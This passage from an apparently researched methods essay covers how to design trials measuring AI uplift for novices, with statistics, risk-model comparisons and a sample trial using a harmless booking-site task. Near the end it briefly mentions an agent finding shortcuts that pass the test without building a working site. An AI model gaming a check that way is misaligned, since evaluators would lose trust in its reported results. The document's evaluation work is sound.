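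Each participant now has a plan rating, a stage count and a yes or no for completion. Suppose the agent raises the share of plans that raters consider workable from 30% to 60%, and the share of participants who complete the task from 5% to 60%. The uplift ratio is then 2 for plans and 12 for completion. Both ratios come from the same people, model, task and interface, so they can differ only because of the measure and chance.

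Participants should write their plans before the agent starts work, because otherwise they may just describe what it did. Besides the usual blinding, raters should not know which sites worked, because knowing that a site failed makes it easier to find faults in its plan.

Writing a plan may help people finish. To check, researchers can ask a random half of each group to skip the plan, then compare the two halves' completion rates. If planning helps the internet group more than the agent group, asking everyone for a plan would make the agent's uplift look smaller than it would be in normal use.

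A third group could use the same model as a chat assistant. The researchers could then see how the interface affects each measure, and test whether plan ratings are a better surrogate for chat assistants than for agents. Prentice noted that this kind of test is possible with data on both the surrogate and the true outcome. Among people with similar plan ratings, the researchers would check whether those with the agent finished more often than those without it. If they did, the plan ratings would not have captured all of the agent's effect.

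This test can mislead, as can a comparison of finishers' speeds, because a novice who wrote a good plan with AI may be less capable than one who wrote an equally good plan alone. Measuring everyone's skill before the trial would reduce this problem but probably not eliminate it.

The three estimates also come from the same participants, so they tend to err in the same direction. If the agent group happened to include more capable people, its plan scores, stage counts and completion rate would all be inflated. To calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two estimates, researchers can repeatedly resample participants, keeping each person's three results together, and recalculate the difference each time.

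Even a large trial of this design could not show whether uplift in plans predicts uplift in completion. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains, using medical examples, that a single trial can show whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome, but it takes several trials to show whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the final outcome. In the tennis trial, good planners might finish more often in both groups, which would make plan ratings look useful, but an AI could still improve everyone's plan without helping anyone finish. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with different tasks and different AI systems to find out.

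Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Hong and colleagues recorded both stages and completions for the same novices but did not collect ratings of their plans. Si and colleagues collected ratings before and after execution, but they compared AI ideas with human ideas rather than randomly assigning people access to AI. Combining the measures is practical for a booking site or a harmless laboratory procedure. For a task too dangerous to carry out, researchers would have to assume that plan ratings predict success about as well as they do for a harmless substitute.

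## Choosing the outcome before a trial begins

Researchers should choose the outcome measure before the trial begins, based on the decision the trial will inform. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick a measure that supports the conclusion they prefer.

### Matching the measure to the decision

AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which the developer must add safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" come without numbers, which makes the thresholds hard to enforce consistently. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs completion rates, because a novice who gets stuck halfway has not carried out an attack. The threshold could be a rise of 15 percentage points in the completion rate, which METR gives as an example of an uplift that would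 matter. Percentage points suit this decision better than a ratio because they show how many more people in every hundred could do the task.

The definition of success should also fit the attacker the developer is worried about. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests a yes-or-no outcome if that attacker is a lone, unskilled person with limited equipment. If the attacker would need a minimum quantity of something, the trial could instead measure how much of a harmless substitute each participant produces.

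Checkpoints are more useful for deciding where to put safeguards. In the chain model, if AI multiplies the pass rate at one stage by some factor, a safeguard that removes its help there divides the completion rate by the same factor. Completion would fall to two-thirds of its previous level if AI had raised the stage's pass rate from 60% to 90%, and to one-twelfth if AI had raised it from 5% to 60%. This assumes that novices can't get the same help elsewhere.

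Plan ratings are best kept for tasks that volunteers cannot safely attempt. Even a very good rating for an agent is mainly a reason to investigate further.

### What a risk model needs from a trial

Some researchers want to go beyond thresholds and estimate how much harm AI would add. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the yearly attempts by each, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, which starts from the risk without AI and estimates how AI changes each factor.

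For the chance of success, the models divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups. An attacker must succeed at every step included in the model, so

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × ...

Each probability in this formula applies only to attackers who have reached that step, so, unlike the simple chain model, the formula does not require the steps to be independent.

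The probabilities with AI are largely expert guesses. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if an AI could solve benchmark problems of increasing difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts. The results suggested that the AI of 2025 raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and say that controlled uplift studies would ideally replace such guesses.

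A trial could supply success rates for each step, with and without AI, if its checkpoints matched the steps in the model and its participants resembled the attackers. Multiplying the rates from a sequential trial would give the correct overall success rate, but the individual rates could still mislead decisions about where to put safeguards. In the earlier example of strong and weak participants, AI helped both groups, yet the pass rate among those who reached stage 2 fell from 75% to 55%. Murray and colleagues divide the total change in success among the steps according to how much each probability rose or fell, so their method would wrongly show AI making stage 2 harder.

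A trial for a risk model therefore needs two sets of results, one from people working through the whole task and one from everyone attempting each later stage from a prepared starting point. Recording how well people complete each step would also help, because steps in the models either succeed or fail. For example, an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none.

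Even an excellent trial assigns the task to every participant, so it can't show how many people would attempt an attack because AI had made it easier. It also tests only existing systems. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks partly because these let them estimate the risk from more capable models in advance.

### Rich description or strict tests

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on a single measure and a significance test. After the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argued that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for these studies, because people differ too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommended giving observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the measurements.

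Kelly and colleagues would make the usual approach stricter by having researchers name one primary outcome in advance, or a combination of outcomes with justified weights, and tie it to the decision the trial is meant to inform. For a new claim about AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues would require a p-value below 0.005 rather than 0.05. When AI has no effect, this cuts the chance of a false positive from 5% to 0.5%, which matters in a young field where early mistakes can set precedents. They would relax this threshold for direct replications and very large registered trials.

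When effects are modest, the stricter level requires many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 10% to 30%, a trial needs about 60 people in each group at the 0.05 level and about 100 at 0.005. Active Site found that people with AI succeeded sooner at cell culture, but the p-value of 0.02 would not meet the 0.005 level. Kelly and colleagues would call such a result suggestive rather than discard it.

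With agents, however, the effects may be large enough for small trials to meet the standard. If one of 20 novices finishes without AI and 12 of 20 finish with an agent, the p-value is about 0.0004.

Description can reveal things in a small study that no test would, such as the AI's advice about nonexistent buttons at Los Alamos, but it cannot show whether one group did better because of AI or luck. The Los Alamos paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trial looking for success that occurs about 1% of the time should have at least 100 people with AI. With exactly 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no successes. About 300 people would reduce that chance to 5%.

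The paper also argues that regulators and developers do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. This is hard to reconcile with the standard industry practice that Murray and colleagues describe, in which a test result above a set level triggers safeguards. A developer following that practice must still decide whether the result is high enough to trigger them, however detailed its description is.

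A strict significance threshold can also be falsely reassuring, because a p-value above 0.005 does not show that uplift is small. Missing a danger may do more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. To support a claim of safety, researchers need a confidence interval that lies entirely below the level of concern. Kelly and colleagues recommend considering equivalence tests, which serve this purpose.

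To name the outcome in advance, researchers must also know what to measure, and the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed often found this difficult. One who was working on a cybersecurity study worried about whether the practice systems resembled real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another said that studies have to restrict participants to a few routes to be feasible, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Recruiting more participants could make a result more statistically significant, but it would not solve either problem.

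The interviewees suggested using several indicators and measuring parts of a task separately, much as the Los Alamos paper does. One proposed asking subject experts and decision-makers before the trial how well the harmless task represents the real one, and registering what they think each possible result would mean. This would make it harder to dismiss the task as unrealistic after an unwelcome result.

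Rapid changes in AI can disrupt a trial while it is running and make its results out of date. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. If that happened during a three-month study, early and late participants would have used different systems. Kelly and colleagues recommend using a fixed model version, but they acknowledge that this does not stop results from going out of date. They also acknowledge that agents may change how people work with AI in ways their guidelines do not anticipate. Descriptions of how people use a particular model also go out of date.

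In a post for METR, Luca Righetti draws lessons from the Active Site trial, during which companies released four new frontier models. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases. These trials would check whether quicker benchmarks predict what people can do. The Los Alamos paper similarly recommends turning the findings of a few large trials into benchmarks. Righetti adds that his proposal works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

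His other lessons are about what makes a trial worth running. By his figures, Active Site's trial cost more than one leading biology benchmark (about $0.4 million) and less than another (about $2.9 million), and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model is fairly easy. Forecasts made before the trial showed how surprising its result was, and the success rate without AI gave later trials a baseline. Because novices may use AI less well than determined attackers would, he advises against relying on trials alone. He also wants companies to develop safeguards, and consider which results should trigger them, before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

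A trial of novices with agents can combine these positions by using one registered completion measure to settle the threshold question and detailed records to explain the result. The 0.005 significance level is a reasonable standard for claiming that AI has an effect, but a poor one for deciding that it is safe.

### Combining several measures

Each extra measure increases the chance of a false positive. If AI has no effect and researchers run four independent tests at the 0.05 significance level, they have a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for each of the four. This is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as stages and completion do.

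Researchers can also test outcomes in a fixed order, such as completion, then stages passed, then time. Each test uses the full significance level, but researchers must stop making firm claims at the first test that fails. *Applying the win ratio method in clinical trials of orphan drugs* warns that this can hide important benefits in later outcomes. Active Site's trial had only nine completions, so testing would have stopped at the first outcome.

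A ranked composite avoids that problem by combining the measures into a single result. Cardiologists often use one called the win ratio. Researchers compare every person in the AI group with every person in the control group. If only one of the two finished, that person wins. If both or neither finished, the one who passed more stages wins. If they passed the same number, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs the AI group won divided by the number it lost.

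*The win ratio in cardiology trials* says the method's main strength is that it gives priority to the most important outcome. But it does so only within each pair. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that the ratio ignores ties and gives a win the same weight whichever outcome decided it. The two AI systems in the earlier five-stage examples show why the second objection is serious for uplift trials. One helped equally at every stage, and the other helped only at the start of a task with a very hard final stage.

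| | Even help | Early help |
|---|---|---|
| Completion without AI | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Completion with AI | 32.8% | 1.5% |
| Pairs won by the AI group | 60% | 65% |
| Pairs lost by the AI group | 22% | 19% |
| Ties | 18% | 16% |
| Win ratio | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Share of wins decided by completion | 50% | 2% |

The AI that enables hardly anyone to finish has the higher win ratio, even though the rule compares completion first, because almost all its wins come from pairs in which neither participant finished. A ranked composite can therefore help detect whether AI makes some difference, especially when completions are rare, but researchers should not use it to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Those who use one should also report how many wins each outcome decided.

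### A specification for one trial

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its agent lets novices set up and run an online service. The tennis club's booking site can serve as the harmless task. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part of the trial | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A rise of 15 percentage points in completion |
| Participants | 240 adults who have never programmed or run a server |
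| Groups | 120 with the agent and the internet, 120 with the internet only, assigned at random |
| Agent | One fixed version with fixed settings, logged at every session |
| End state | On a server supplied by the researchers, members can log in and book a court, nobody can book a slot that is already taken, members' phone numbers stay private, and bookings are still there the next morning |
| Independent check | A tester who does not know the participant's group tries all of this from outside |
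| Checkpoints | The page loads on another phone; login works; a booking goes through; it is there the next morning; a double booking fails; phone numbers stay private |
| Time limit | 12 working hours over three days, with progress recorded every ten minutes |
| Computing limit | Five times the most that any successful pilot attempt used |
| Submissions | One, with no feedback from the tester beforehand |
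| Primary outcome | Completion within the limits, counting everyone in their assigned group |
| Secondary outcomes, in order | Checkpoints passed; time to finish, counting non-finishers at 12 hours |

All participants should practise with an agent before random assignment, because researchers could otherwise mistake unfamiliarity for a limit of the agent. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an agent did not help professional developers complete more tasks or work faster, and their inexperience with agents was a major reason. From the first test day to the second, the quality of the code they produced with the agent moved closer to the quality of the code they wrote without it, though the gap in how well the code worked mostly remained.

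The instructions should mention everything the tester will check, but in the words a club secretary would use, not as a technical list. Participants then have a fair chance to succeed but still have to work out what to ask for. Before the tester looks at the site, participants also say whether they think it works.

During the 12 hours, staff repair only faulty trial equipment, and the participant gets the lost time back. Afterwards, anyone who has not finished gets an extra four-hour session, in which they receive a working version of the first stage they failed and carry on from there. Unlike the help that Los Alamos staff gave during the task, this rescue cannot affect the primary outcome, and it provides more data on the later stages. To compare the groups fairly at one stage, researchers would also need participants who finished to attempt that stage from the same prepared version.

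A pilot with 20 other novices in each group can reveal floor and ceiling effects, but it gives only a rough estimate of completion rates. Even if none of the 20 people without AI finish, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The researchers should also run the agent alone 20 times, which can expose shortcuts, such as a way to pass the test without building a working site. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using agents as pilot participants.

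If hardly anyone finishes in either group, the researchers can allow more time or simplify the website. If nearly everyone finishes in both, they can add a requirement, such as taking payments. If nearly everyone with the agent finishes and few people without it do, they can keep the task as it is. The results would leave too little room to measure improvement by a better agent, but the trial could still show that this one has crossed the threshold.

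The Los Alamos paper suggests making tasks harder for the control group with obstacles such as incomplete or mislabelled materials. These can inflate the measured uplift if a real attacker would not face them, so the researchers should explain why each one fits the threat they are studying. They must settle all changes before the main trial starts, and report them.

CONSORT (2025), a reporting standard for medical trials, requires both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose six of the 120 people without the agent finish, and 36 of the 120 with it:

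| Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, internet only | 5% | |
| Completion, with the agent | 30% | |
| Absolute uplift | 25 points | 16 to 34 points |
| Relative uplift (risk ratio) | 6.0 | 2.6 to 13.7 |

The p-value is far below 0.005, so the agent clearly helps. Whether the uplift exceeds 15 points depends on the confidence level. The 95% interval lies just above 15 points, but the 99.5% interval, which corresponds to the 0.005 level, runs from 12 to 38 points.

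The developer should therefore choose the confidence levels before the trial, and can use a different one for each conclusion. For example, it could tighten safeguards if the whole 95% interval is above 15 points, but declare uplift below the threshold only if the whole 99.5% interval is below 15. Under that rule, the developer would tighten safeguards after seeing these results. If it had required the 99.5% interval for both conclusions, the results would have been inconclusive.
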